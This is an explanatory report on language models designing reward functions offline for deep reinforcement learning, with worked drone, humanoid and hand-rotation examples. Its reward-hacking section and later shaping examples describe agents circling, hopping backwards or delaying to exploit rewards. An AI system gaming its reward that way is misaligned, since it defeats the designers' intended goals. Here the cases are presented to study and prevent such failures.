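# Large Language Models as Offline Reward Designers for Deep Reinforcement Learning

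## Why reward functions are hard to write by hand, and how learning speed and stability are measured

In deep reinforcement learning (DRL), a neural network learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. A reward function, which is a formula or piece of code, returns the reward as a number after each action. People have usually written this function themselves and adjusted it until the trained system behaved acceptably. Since about 2023, researchers have also used large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, to write reward functions. These models can write the function as code and revise it after reading a summary of how training went.

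An offline reward designer is a language model that writes reward functions only before the trained system goes into service. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Onboard Vision-Language Inference in UAV-Enabled Low-Altitude Economy Networks*, use one to train a drone's flight behaviour. They credit it with better convergence, more stable flight paths and the potential to uncover objectives that a human designer would overlook. Each claim compares the model with a person writing rewards by hand and depends on how one measures speed and stability.

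### States, actions and returns

In the running example, several users on the ground each upload an image and a question to the drone, which answers them with a model it carries on board. The drone must receive the data before it can answer, and radio links weaken with distance, so its flight path affects the delay. The aim is to minimize the longest delay any user experiences.

Time runs in short slots. In each slot the drone observes a state, which includes its position relative to every user, the quality of each radio channel and the amount of data each user still has to send. It then takes an action, here a small movement in three dimensions within legal limits on speed and altitude. The simulator works out the next state, and the reward function returns a number. The rule that maps states to actions is the policy. Training adjusts the policy to raise the discounted return:

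$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count. A reward 20 steps away keeps about 82% of its value at $\gamma = 0.99$, but only about 1% at $\gamma = 0.8$. The same reward function can therefore lead agents with different discount factors to learn different behavior.

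Most of the experiments on language-model reward design train their policies with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced at OpenAI. PPO runs the current policy for a while and estimates the advantage of each action, meaning how much better it turned out than the policy's usual result from that state. It then makes the better actions more likely. The danger is overshooting, since a large change based on one batch of experience can ruin a policy that was working. PPO therefore tracks the ratio $\rho_t$ between an action's new and old probability, and maximises

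$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

where $\hat{A}_t$ is the estimated advantage. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the algorithm gains nothing by pushing the ratio beyond 1.2 for a good action or below 0.8 for a bad one. Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Clipping at 0.2 gave an average of 0.82. Without any limit on the update the average was −0.39, because on one task training left the policy far worse than random. So the learning algorithm accounts for some of the stability of any trained policy, whoever wrote the reward.

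### Sparse rewards, dense rewards and hand-tuned weights

The most faithful reward for the drone would be 1 if every user's data arrives before a deadline and 0 otherwise. Researchers call this reward sparse. An untrained drone moving at random will almost never earn the 1, and until it does, it has nothing to learn from. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) attributes slow learning under sparse rewards to this delay in feedback.

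A dense reward gives the agent a usable number at most steps. For the drone it might be

$$r = w_1 \cdot \text{data received} + w_2 \cdot \text{progress toward the neediest user} - w_3 \cdot \text{energy used}.$$

Adding intermediate rewards of this kind is called reward shaping. The standard reward for a simulated two-legged walker is built the same way. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it as a combination of rewards for survival and forward movement and a penalty for control effort. *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that choosing the terms of a reward takes expert input, whether the designer splits the goal into sub-goals or rewards useful side objectives.

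The weights are hard to choose because nothing in the task fixes how many megabits are worth one joule, so the designer guesses, trains a policy, watches it and changes the numbers. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes this process in eight self-driving publications, based on the researchers' own explanations. In all eight cases, they had written a linear sum and then altered its weights or terms by trial and error until the policy satisfied them.

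*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark study of automated reward design, describes a trade-off between how easily an agent can learn from a reward and how well that reward matches what the designer wants. Designers who tune rewards by hand are looking for a tolerable compromise between the two.

### Reward hacking

An agent is reward hacking when it earns a high reward without doing what the designer wanted. A well-known case is CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that awards points for hitting targets along the route but not for progress around the course. According to OpenAI's *Faulty Reward Functions*, the researchers who trained an agent on the game had assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. But the best policy under that reward was to go in circles and hit the same green blocks over and over (DeepMind, 2020).

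The learning algorithm worked correctly. The agent learned the behavior that the reward encouraged, and a stronger algorithm would have learned it sooner. The drone's designer could make the same mistake by rewarding the drone whenever it moves closer to a user without penalizing it for moving away. A drone that shuttles back and forth would then earn more reward than one that collects the data and finishes. Potential-based shaping, a restricted way of adding intermediate rewards, avoids this particular problem.

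Rewards that specialists write for public benchmarks have the same weakness. HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for simulated humanoid robots, includes rewards for walking and crawling. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes two scripted policies, one that hops while facing backwards and another that rocks in place. Both earned about as much reward as the best trained policies. Of 67 trained policies, nine earned more than 75% of the available reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural.

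There is also a theoretical reason why a designer who writes a stand-in for the real goal cannot count on careful drafting alone to rule out hacking. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* calls a pair of reward functions unhackable if improving a policy under one can never make it worse under the other. Over the set of all stochastic policies, this holds only when one of the two rewards is constant, and an agent can learn nothing from a constant reward. Unhackable pairs do exist for narrower sets of policies.

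### How experts design rewards

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct evidence on human reward design, drawn from a survey, a set of computational experiments and a user study. The survey covered 24 practitioners who had each designed a reward function within the past year. Twenty-two of them (92%) had refined their most recent one by trial and error.

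Later papers sometimes cite a second figure from the same survey. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), which describes an influential system for language-model reward design, reports that 89% of respondents considered their rewards sub-optimal. The published answers do not support this. Respondents were asked about suboptimal behaviour in the trained agent, and four of the 24 reported none, which leaves at most 20, or 83%. They did not always blame the reward either, since eleven had changed the learning algorithm or its settings in response. Seven had caught the agent exploiting a loophole in the reward. The 89% figure is best left out, but the 92% figure is sound, though it comes from a small sample of 24 people.

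Booth and colleagues used a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and thirst returns with a probability of 10% at each step. The task metric, which measures real success, is the number of steps out of 200 on which the agent is not hungry. A reward function here consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They tested 5,196 reward functions with Q-learning, a simple algorithm that learns a value for each action in each state, and ranked them by the task metric.

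How well a reward function worked depended on the algorithm's settings, and the ranking of functions barely survived a change in them. Between pairs of discount factors, and between two learning rates, the rank correlation was between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. With one function, the agent was well fed for roughly 5,000 to 20,000 steps over the whole of training at a discount factor of 0.99, and for 87,000 to 102,000 at 0.8. Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. Across 107 hand-written functions, the rankings under PPO and under DDQN, a deep version of Q-learning, were unrelated (−0.04). The rankings under PPO and A2C, which are more similar algorithms, agreed somewhat better (0.25).

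Booth and colleagues describe this as overfitting a reward to an algorithm. It makes human-written and model-written rewards harder to compare, because a reward that performs better with one algorithm and one set of hyperparameters may only be better suited to that set-up.

In the user study, 30 people each had an hour to train the best agent they could on the same task. The study called them experts, though most were doctoral students and seven were undergraduates. The task was small, yet in 53% of cases the submitted reward did not encode it; that is, in at least one layout of food and water, the best policy under that reward was the wrong one. Among the 22 participants whose records allowed the test, 15 had overfitted, meaning they had tried and dropped a reward that did much better than the one they submitted under at least one standard algorithm. Almost everyone shaped the reward, although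 agents could learn from the plain task metric.

The most common error was to score each state by how good it seemed in itself, which 83% of participants did. The agent adds up these scores over time, but only 30% of participants said anything to show that they had considered this. One participant reasoned that being hungry but not thirsty is better than being both hungry and thirsty, and gave the first state a reward of 0.3. Under that reward, the best policy is to stay at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 each time. The percentages come from a single toy domain, which limits how far they generalise, but the same mistake would be just as easy to make in a harder task.

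### The case for and against hand-crafted rewards

Li and colleagues argue that hand-crafted rewards rely on ad hoc rules, adapt poorly when conditions change, and reflect their designers' biases. The user study supports the point about bias, since most participants approached the task in the same short-sighted way, considering one state at a time. Hand-written rewards can also omit something important. In a simulated care task from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a robot scratches a patient's itch. One policy scored well on the benchmark's own reward even though it once pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. It scored poorly on the benchmark's separate reward for human preferences. Contact force is hard to see on video, so a designer who only watched the robot could have missed the problem too.

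However, a hand-crafted reward can include knowledge that is hard to get any other way. A radio engineer knows roughly how fast a link degrades as the drone flies away, and can write that into a reward term. A short weighted sum is also predictable, because a colleague can read it, work out what it rewards and trace bad behaviour to a particular weight. Half of the participants in the user study did this at least once, naming a specific fault before they edited the reward. Sometimes a reward needs very little design, and of the 107 hand-written functions, the task metric alone performed best under both PPO and A2C.

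The charge that hand-written rewards are ad hoc seems the weakest of the three, because a language model that writes a weighted sum also has to pick weights, and the task doesn't determine them any more for a model than for a person. The model could have an advantage in how many alternatives it can try and how wide a range of considerations it might include, but both need to be tested by experiment.

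### Two other uses of language models and "offline"

A language model can also supply the reward directly, without writing any code. *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) used this method to train agents for simple bargaining and matrix games. A user described the behaviour they wanted or gave a few examples. During training, GPT-3 received the user's input and a text account of what the agent had just done, and answered whether the behaviour fitted. A small program turned the answer into a reward of 1 or 0. The resulting agents matched users' objectives more accurately than baseline agents by an average of 35%.

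Like Li and colleagues' drone, Kwon and colleagues' agents do not need the language model once training is over. But GPT-3 judged episodes during their training, and a new kind of episode needs a new judgment. An offline reward designer produces a function that anyone can inspect and that a simulator can run millions of times without calling the model again. The distinction is less clear in small problems. For their two simplest games, Kwon and colleagues collected GPT-3's answers in a batch and reused them to reduce the number of queries.

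In offline reward design, "offline" refers only to when the language model designs the reward. The agent usually still trains by interacting with a simulator. In offline reinforcement learning, by contrast, the agent learns from a fixed log of past experience and takes no actions during training.

### Measuring speed and stability

If two candidate reward functions for the drone have each trained a policy, comparing the policies' average rewards doesn't show which policy is better. Multiplying a reward function by ten multiplies every return by ten but leaves the best policy unchanged. Li and colleagues include a sample prompt in which the candidate with the lower average reward serves users faster. At the same point in training, one candidate has an average reward of 67.38 and a delay of 21.85 seconds, while the other has an average reward of 10.54 and a delay of 19.93 seconds.

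A fair comparison needs a task metric that is the same for every candidate and separate from all of them. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* writes the designer's problem as

$$R^* \in \arg\max_{R}\ \mathbb{E}\left[F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))\right]$$

where $\mathcal{A}_M(R)$ is the policy that results from training in environment $M$ on reward $R$, and $F$ is the task metric, also called the fitness function. The agent maximises $R$. The designer cares about $F$. For the drone, $F$ would be the delay of the worst-served user, with a shorter delay scoring higher.

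"Faster" and "more stable" can then refer to several different measurements of the task metric or of the behaviour itself.

| Measure | What researchers compute | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence speed | Environment steps until the task metric reaches a set level | A later collapse |
| Final performance | Average task metric over the last stretch of training | How long the agent took to get there |
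| Late-training variation | Spread of the task metric over the last episodes or checkpoints of one run | Differences between runs |
| Seed variation | Spread of final results over runs that differ only in their seed, the number that fixes a run's randomness | Swings within a run |
| Smoothness of behaviour | Size of the change from one action to the next | Whether the agent achieves the task |

Measured convergence speed depends on the performance level chosen as the target. The reward that first brings the drone's delay down to 15 seconds may not be the first to reach 12. Runs that never reach the target should also be reported, since averaging only the successful ones makes an unreliable reward look better than it is. Measurement usually starts with the final training run, so it excludes the computation already used to search for the reward.

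Some researchers average performance over all of training instead, which favours fast learners. Schulman and colleagues used both this average and the average over the last 100 episodes to score the same training runs of three algorithms on 49 Atari games. PPO won 30 games and ACER won 18 when all of training counted, but PPO won 19 and ACER won 28 when only the last 100 episodes did.

The term "stability" causes more confusion because it covers the last three rows of the table, and a policy can do well on one and badly on another. Reporting methods can also hide instability. Ma and colleagues, for example, take the best of ten checkpoints from each run, so readers can't tell from the score whether a policy got worse after its peak.

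Results often vary more between seeds than readers expect. In one of Booth and colleagues' tests, a reward function averaged 232,055 well-fed steps with DDQN and 107 with A2C over ten runs. They singled it out because of that gap and repeated the test with 30 runs. The intervals then centred on about 139,000 for DDQN and about 15,000 for A2C, so the difference was real but smaller than the first ten runs had suggested. A comparison of two rewards on three or five seeds each deserves similar caution, especially if someone picked the winner from many candidates.

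Smoothness needs to be measured separately because the task metric may not capture it. On HumanoidBench, policies that scored well at walking and crawling flailed frantically. A drone could similarly collect its data on time while constantly making sharp turns, and a delay measurement that stayed steady from one checkpoint to the next would not reveal this.

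## How a language model writes and refines a reward function before deployment

Once a designer has chosen a task metric, finding a good reward function becomes a search problem. In each round, a language model writes several candidate rewards, a simulator trains a policy on each, and the model uses the results to revise the rewards.

### A search around a training loop

The designer's problem is still to find the reward function $R$ whose trained policy, $\mathcal{A}_M(R)$, scores highest on the task metric $F$. With $\mathcal{R}$ as the set of possible reward functions, spelling out the training step gives

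$$\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} F\big(\mathcal{A}_M(R)\big), \qquad \mathcal{A}_M(R) \approx \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

The expression on the right is ordinary reinforcement learning, which holds $R$ fixed and looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest discounted return. The expression on the left adds an outer search over reward functions, where each one is scored by how well the resulting policy does the task. The "approximately equal" sign matters because PPO rarely reaches the true optimum, so the outer search can overfit a reward to one algorithm, as the human designers in Booth and colleagues' study did.

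Training on $F$ directly is often impractical because $F$ can be a sparse reward. In one of Eureka's tasks, $F$ is 1 if a robot arm has opened a cabinet past a set point and 0 otherwise.

The outer search is also hard because no formula gives the effect of a code change on $F$, so the only way to evaluate a reward function is to train a policy on it. *Self-Refined Large Language Model as Automated Reward Function Designer* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) points out that earlier automated methods tuned the numbers in a reward template that a person had written. A language model writes the whole function, so it can also add, drop or restructure terms. Its weights stay fixed throughout the search, so information from earlier rounds can reach it only through the prompt.

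The loop looks like this, with $I$ rounds and $K$ candidates per round:

```
prompt = role + task description + environment code + output format
best = none
for each of I rounds:
    candidates = K reward functions from the language model
    for each candidate R:
        discard R if its code fails on test inputs
        policy = train(R) in the simulator
        score = F(policy)
    winner = highest-scoring candidate of this round
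    if winner beats best: best = winner
    prompt = original prompt + winner's code + score + training summary
final policy = train(best) from scratch, repeated with several seeds
deploy the final policy without the language model
```

Eureka's version is similar. Each round builds on the best function from the previous round, even if an earlier round produced a better one, and the program keeps the best function found so far until the end. *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a rollback. If every candidate in a round scores too far below the best so far, the next round returns to the earlier set of reward components.

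### What goes into the prompt

In the drone example, Li and colleagues first give the model the role of a senior researcher in reinforcement learning and drone trajectories. They then describe the task and explain that a separate algorithm has already fixed the image resolution and transmit power, so the reward only has to deal with the flight path. After that, they include snippets of the environment's code. Finally, they ask for $K$ diverse reward functions in executable Python, packaged as JSON, a text format that programs can read. They also instruct the model not to rely on information missing from the prompt, to reduce invented details.

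The code snippets matter because a reward function can use only the quantities that the simulator exposes, under their exact names. Ma and colleagues rely on the snippets most heavily. Their task descriptions can be a single sentence, such as making the humanoid run as fast as possible, and the language model gets the remaining details from the environment's source code. A script extracts only the code that computes observations, which shortens the prompt and hides the simulator's internal workings. They also leave out any reward code that came with the environment.

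Song and colleagues list the available variables and their dimensions in words and give no code. They require the function to use only those variables and forbid unknown quantities such as desired joint positions.

The required output format affects what the loop can do later. Eureka's functions must return the total reward and a dictionary, or labelled list, of each component's value. Without that dictionary, the program could report only the total. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, give the function a small memory that lasts for one episode, so it can give a bonus the first time the agent picks up a key without repeating it at every step.

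### Sampling candidates and checking their code

A first draft of a reward function may not run, so Eureka samples 16 drafts independently per round. If each draft fails with probability $p$, all 16 fail with probability $p^{16}$, which is about 3% when $p$ is 0.8. Ma and colleagues found at least one working function in the first batch for every environment they tried.

Li and colleagues' sample prompt asks for all $K$ functions in a single reply. Each function the model writes depends on the earlier ones, so the functions are not independent samples, and one misunderstanding could spoil the whole list. But the model can also make each new function different from the earlier ones.

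Before training, a program should check each function in a sandbox, which limits what the code can do. Wang and colleagues allow only a few harmless operations, such as basic mathematics, and run the function on dummy inputs. If it crashes, the model receives the error message and gets up to three more attempts. These restrictions catch accidents but would not stop a determined attacker.

How often code fails depends on the model. In one experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 5 together produced 156 accepted functions and no rejected attempts, while DeepSeek V4 Pro produced 80 accepted functions and 29 rejected attempts. Of those 29, 14 had no function that the program could find in the reply, 11 tried to import forbidden modules, three returned the wrong kind of output, and one used an undefined name.

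*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of methods that learn from language feedback, requires generated reward code to compile, run and reflect the original intent. A sandbox tests the first two requirements but not the third. A function that rewards the drone for flying away from its users would pass, and the mistake would show up only in the behaviour of a trained policy.

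### Training and scoring

Training usually takes the most computation. Ma and colleagues give each candidate one PPO run with the benchmark's default settings. Others compare candidates using a shorter probe run, then fully train only the best one. In their grid worlds, Wang and colleagues use 500 episodes for a probe and 3,000 for the final training. Liu and colleagues use 3,000 epochs (training cycles) for a probe and 20,000 for the final training.

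A probe run saves computation but favours rewards that help early in training. In Li and colleagues' sample prompt, the reward that was ahead at iteration 40 also finished ahead of the other candidate, with a delay of 12.36 seconds against 15.07. However, a reward that starts slowly but ends up better could still be discarded at this stage.

The program then scores each policy with the task metric. For a four-legged robot that has to run straight, Song and colleagues count a trial as a success if the robot maintains a speed of at least 2 metres per second from 0.8 seconds until the trial ends at 5 seconds. It must also stay within 2 metres of its line and keep its body at least half a metre off the ground. They run 100 trials per policy and report the share that succeed.

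When each candidate reward gets only one training run, luck affects which one is selected. If all 16 rewards in a batch were equally good and their scores differed only through normally distributed noise, the top score would still be, on average, about 1.8 standard deviations above the true value. Eureka's final evaluation trains with the chosen reward five more times and averages the results, which removes most of this inflation from the reported score but can't recover a better candidate that was rejected after an unlucky run.

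### Reward reflection

A score alone shows the language model how well a reward worked but not which part to change. Ma and colleagues address this with what they call reward reflection. At intervals during training, the program records the task metric and the value of every reward component. It then writes these into the next prompt as lists of numbers, with each list's maximum, mean and minimum.

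The prompt also includes advice on how to read the lists. If success stays near zero, the model should rewrite the entire function. If a component hardly changes during training, the model should rescale, rewrite or remove it, and if one component is far larger than the others, the model should shrink it. When the researchers left out the component values and reported only the task metric, the average score on one set of benchmark tasks fell by 28.6%.

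In a published log for the running humanoid, the reward had two terms, $e^{v}$ for forward speed $v$ and $e^{h}$ for torso height $h$. During training, the speed term grew from about 1 to 204, while the height term stayed close to 3.3. The humanoid could therefore gain far more reward by speeding up slightly than by improving its posture.

In response, the model divided the speed by 5 and the height by 10 inside the exponentials. At the same speed and height, the terms would be about 2.9 and 1.1, so neither dominates the other. The model also added a penalty for large actions, and the task score rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

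The model can misread the numbers from reward reflection, however, because they show what happened and the model has to guess why. It took the flat height term as a sign that the term had little effect on learning, but a humanoid that was already upright would have produced the same flat line.

Other systems give different feedback. Song and colleagues start with an overall verdict of "good" or "bad", then give details such as average speeds and the success rate, and they keep earlier feedback in the prompt. Eureka keeps only the last reward and its reflection, to save space. Li and colleagues report the scores of all the candidates and can add a person's comment. In their sample prompt, they then ask the model to refine the best few and write new candidates to fill the remaining places. Wang and colleagues add automatic warnings about likely faults.

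### A revision to a hand-rotation reward

Ma and colleagues use a reward for a simulated five-fingered hand to illustrate the kinds of edits the model makes. The hand must turn an object to a target orientation. In the table, $d$ measures how far the object's orientation is from the target, $x$ is the distance from the object to the nearest fingertip, and $\omega$ is the object's rotation speed.

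| Part of the reward | First draft | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Orientation | $e^{-20d}$ | $0.5\,e^{-30d}$ |
| Fingertip distance | $+x$ | $+0.3\,e^{-10x}$, capped at 0.3 |
| Rotation speed | none | $-0.2\,e^{-5(\omega-0.5)}$ when $\omega > 0.5$ |

The change from 20 to 30 raises what the code calls a temperature, which sets how sharply the reward falls away from the target. Without the new weight of 0.5, the reward for an object 45 degrees off target drops from 0.47 to 0.32, and at 90 degrees it drops from 0.05 to 0.01. Turning the object from 45 degrees to 15 degrees now adds 0.56 to the reward instead of 0.45, while turning it from 90 to 45 adds less than before. The edit encourages precision near the target but gives weaker guidance further away.

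The edit does not fix one fault in the orientation term. The code represents each orientation as a quaternion, a set of four numbers, and a quaternion and its negative describe the same orientation. If the object's and the target's quaternions have opposite signs, $d$ takes its largest value even when the object's orientation matches the target exactly, and the term gives almost no reward.

The distance edit corrects a more obvious error. As printed, the first draft adds the raw distance to the reward, so it rewards the hand more the further its fingers are from the object. The exponential reverses this. A fingertip 5 centimetres from the object's centre gets 0.61 before weighting, and one 20 centimetres away gets 0.14. The exponential also gives the term a fixed range, so it can't outweigh the orientation term. The explicit cap has no effect, because the exponential of a negative number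 never exceeds 1.

Above its threshold of 0.5, the rotation-speed penalty shrinks as the hand spins the object faster, although its name suggests the opposite. Just above the threshold, it subtracts almost the full 0.2 from the reward. At a speed of 1 it is less than a tenth of that, and at a speed of 2 it is practically zero.

A separate log for the same task contains a penalty of the same shape, with a threshold of 5. The model described it as a penalty for large angular velocities, but the code penalizes slow turns. The score still rose from 9.29 to 10.43 consecutive successes. Each version was trained only once, so the gain could be luck, or discouraging slow turns could have helped. Either way, the loop keeps whatever scores well, even code that does the opposite of its description, so finding out what a generated reward encourages requires working through the formula.

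Wang and colleagues report a more conventional repair in a grid world where the agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The first function gave a reward of 0.25 for opening the door but also 0.01 for every step spent holding the key, so holding it for 25 steps earned as much as opening the door. In the probe run, the agent succeeded 29% of the time. The model removed the per-step bonus and added a reward for reaching new ground, and success rose to 67%. Another revision brought it to 78%, and full training on the final version reached 99%. This example comes from a single seed.

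### Stopping and final training

Eureka always runs for five rounds. Song and colleagues stop as soon as a policy succeeds in at least 95% of trials, or after five revisions. In two of their nine tasks, the first draft of the reward was good enough, and in two others the policy was still below 95% after five revisions. Stopping early saves training runs, but another round might have produced a better reward.

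The final policy is normally trained from scratch. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that discarding the probe-trained policy wastes computation, but they do it because evaluation is simpler when the final result comes from one reward function rather than a succession of them.

### What people still have to supply

The language model writes the reward function automatically, but the loop that refines it depends on a simulator, readable state variables and a task metric supplied from outside.

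The simulator has to be fast because the search may train hundreds of policies, most of them on flawed rewards. Eureka uses Isaac Gym, which runs on graphics processors and can make policy learning up to a thousand times faster. The same search on physical robots would be slow, and a bad reward could damage them.

The variables have to be usable by a short program. In Wang and colleagues' grid worlds, the reward function can look up what the agent is carrying and where it is. They make no claim about tasks with only raw pixels as input. Extra information doesn't always help. In a test with five seeds, removing a written description of events barely affected the key-and-door task but raised success on a harder task from 55% to 87%. The generated code showed that the model tended to write overly specific rules when it had the descriptions, which may explain the result.

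The task metric is the hardest of the three to supply well, because it has to measure what the designer actually wants. Song and colleagues note that their automatic evaluation can't capture qualities such as a robot's gait. For tasks without a suitable metric, Ma and colleagues replace the automatic reflection with comments from a person who watches the policy. Because the person judges the policies, the loop tries only one candidate per round.

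A flawed metric does more damage here than in manual design, because the search tries many rewards and keeps the one that scores highest on the metric. If the metric for the simulated care robot left out contact force, the loop could select a reward that makes the robot press painfully hard, and the feedback would not reveal the problem.

### The cost of the search

Li and colleagues give the cost of reward design as

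$$\text{cost} \approx I \times K \times (C_{\text{LLM}} + C_{\text{eval}})$$

where $C_{\text{LLM}}$ is the cost of one call to the language model and $C_{\text{eval}}$ is the cost of evaluating one candidate. If a single call returns all $K$ functions, as in their sample prompt, the number of calls is smaller than the formula implies. Restarting the whole search multiplies the cost again, and the final training comes on top.

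Eureka searches far more than other systems. It runs five separate searches per task, each with 5 rounds of 16 candidates, so it trains at most $5 \times 5 \times 16 = 400$ candidates per task. The total can be lower because functions that fail to run are never trained.

| Researchers | Candidates per round | Rounds | Separate searches | Most candidate trainings per final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
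| Ma and colleagues | 16 | 5 | 5 | 400 |
| Liu and colleagues | 3 | 9 | 3 | 81 |
| Song and colleagues | 1 | up to 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 | up to 3 | 1 | 3 |

The rows are not equivalent in computing time, because a training run can be a short test or a complete run. Song and colleagues' six runs include the one for the first draft, and all ran on a laptop. Each of Eureka's five searches took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 graphics processors, so a task needed under 40 processor-days, or at most about 2.4 processor-hours per candidate.

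Calls to the language model cost little by comparison. Wang and colleagues logged 466 attempted calls for an estimated $9.49, or about two cents each. For a task that takes hours to simulate, $C_{\text{eval}}$ is therefore nearly all of the cost, and a cheaper language model would save almost nothing. Larger savings come from shorter probe runs or from training fewer candidates, which is one aim of methods such as tree search and Bayesian tuning.

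### Why deployment adds no delay

Once training ends, the policy needs neither the reward function nor the language model that wrote it. Each decision takes only one forward pass, in which the policy network computes an action from the state.

For Li and colleagues' drone, the state contains seven numbers for each of four users, or 28 in all, and the action contains three. If the policy network had two hidden layers of 64 units each, a typical small size, a forward pass would take about 6,000 multiplications. An ordinary processor can do that in well under a millisecond, and the drone chooses only one movement per second. The same network trained on a hand-crafted reward would take just as long. The model that the drone carries to answer users' questions is not used to choose the flight path.

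The policy runs without the language model after deployment, so the model can't help it adapt if conditions change. Once training is over, a generated reward is just as fixed as the hand-crafted rewards that Li and colleagues criticise for adapting poorly to changing conditions. If the drone moves to an area where radio signals behave differently, its operators may have to train a new policy and possibly repeat the search for a reward.

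## What theory says about reward design and learning speed

A reward function determines which policy is best and affects how quickly an algorithm such as PPO finds it. Researchers have an exact result about when an added reward leaves the best policy unchanged. Their results on learning speed are narrower and rest on assumptions that LLM-generated reward code rarely meets.

### Why denser rewards can speed up learning

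Suppose a robot has to make ten correct moves in a row, with four options each time, and one mistake sends it back to the start. If the only reward comes at the end, a robot that moves at random succeeds about once in $4^{10}$ attempts, or roughly once in a million. If it also gets a reward for each correct move, it can learn the moves one at a time, with about four tries per move and around 40 in total.

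Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) point out in *Unpacking Reward Shaping* that algorithms that seek out rarely visited states avoid the exponentially long searches that random exploration can require, but in the worst case they must still visit every state at least once. Intermediate rewards can let the agent skip much of that search.

After first reaching the goal, the agent still has to work out which of its actions helped. If the drone earns its only reward after 200 movements, the useful and useless movements all share the credit, and the agent needs many episodes to tell them apart. A reward that arrives two steps after a useful movement is easier to attribute, because few other movements could explain it.

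Sparse rewards also make training depend on luck. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, trained simulated robot arms five times per task with a sparse reward. Some runs reached the goal by chance and quickly converged on the best policy, but many never reached it and scored zero throughout. A good dense reward could therefore reduce the variation between runs as well as shorten training.

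### A formal result on learning speed

Gupta and colleagues proved that prior knowledge can reduce sample complexity, the amount of interaction an algorithm needs. Their algorithm, UCBVI-Shaped, keeps a table of states and actions and adds an exploration bonus for those it has rarely tried. The prior knowledge takes the form of $\tilde V(s)$, a rough estimate of $V^*(s)$, the highest expected return available from state $s$. The proof assumes that for some number $\beta \ge 1$,

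$$V^*(s) \le \beta \tilde V(s) \quad \text{for every state } s,$$

so the estimate never undervalues a state once it is multiplied by $\beta$. It also assumes that every reward lies between 0 and 1, that episodes last a fixed number of steps $H$, and that no state can occur at two different time steps. A designer can meet the last condition by including the clock in the state.

The algorithm scales its exploration bonuses by the estimate and caps its value predictions at $\beta \tilde V$. Once the capped prediction for an action falls below the value of the best action, the agent stops trying that action. It also stops visiting states that it could reach only through such actions.

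The theorem limits the regret, which is the total shortfall from the best policy's return over $T$ episodes. Leaving out logarithmic factors and smaller terms, the regret is at most proportional to

$$H \beta \tilde V_{\max} \sqrt{|\mathcal{S}_{\text{left}}|\,|\mathcal{A}|\,T}$$

where $|\mathcal{S}_{\text{left}}|$ is the number of states that the estimate could not rule out, $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions, and $\tilde V_{\max}$ is the largest estimate. A comparable bound without shaping has $H^2$ in place of $H\beta\tilde V_{\max}$ and counts every state. Dividing by $T$ gives the average shortfall per episode, so the number of episodes needed to reach a given average is proportional to the number of states left. If the agent starts in the middle of a maze and the estimate rules out one half, the bound on training time also halves.

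In simulated mazes, the shaped algorithm usually accumulated less regret than the original. It improved most in a double corridor, where one side was irrelevant, and much less in a single corridor, where all exploration led the same way. But Gupta and colleagues made their estimates by distorting the true optimal values, which they could compute because the mazes were small. A language model writing a reward for a new task doesn't have those values, and nobody knows the $\beta$ of the reward it writes. PPO also adds the reward to the return instead of using it to cap predictions. The theorem shows how good prior knowledge can shorten a search, but we can't use it to predict how much a particular generated reward will help.

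### How a small bonus can change the best policy

Consider a robot that earns 1 for reaching a goal, which takes at least ten steps, with a discount factor of 0.99. To speed up learning, the designer adds 0.02 for every step on which the robot moves forward. Going straight to the goal then returns

$$0.99^9 + 0.02 \sum_{t=0}^{9} 0.99^t \approx 0.91 + 0.19 = 1.10.$$

The robot could also drive in a circle for ever, moving forward the whole time and never reaching the goal. That returns

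$$0.02 \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} 0.99^t = \frac{0.02}{1 - 0.99} = 2.0.$$

Circling is now better than finishing the task. A time limit would not fix this, because each extra step before the goal raises the return. Arriving on the twentieth step instead of the tenth raises the return to 1.19, so the best policy is to delay and finish on the last allowed step.

Going straight to the goal is best again if the bonus is below $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$, or about 0.0101 per step. At a discount factor of 0.999, this threshold drops to about 0.001. A person or language model therefore has to know the discount factor and the size of the goal reward to choose a safe bonus.

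This has happened in practice. In a 1998 experiment quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on reward shaping, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

### Potential-based shaping

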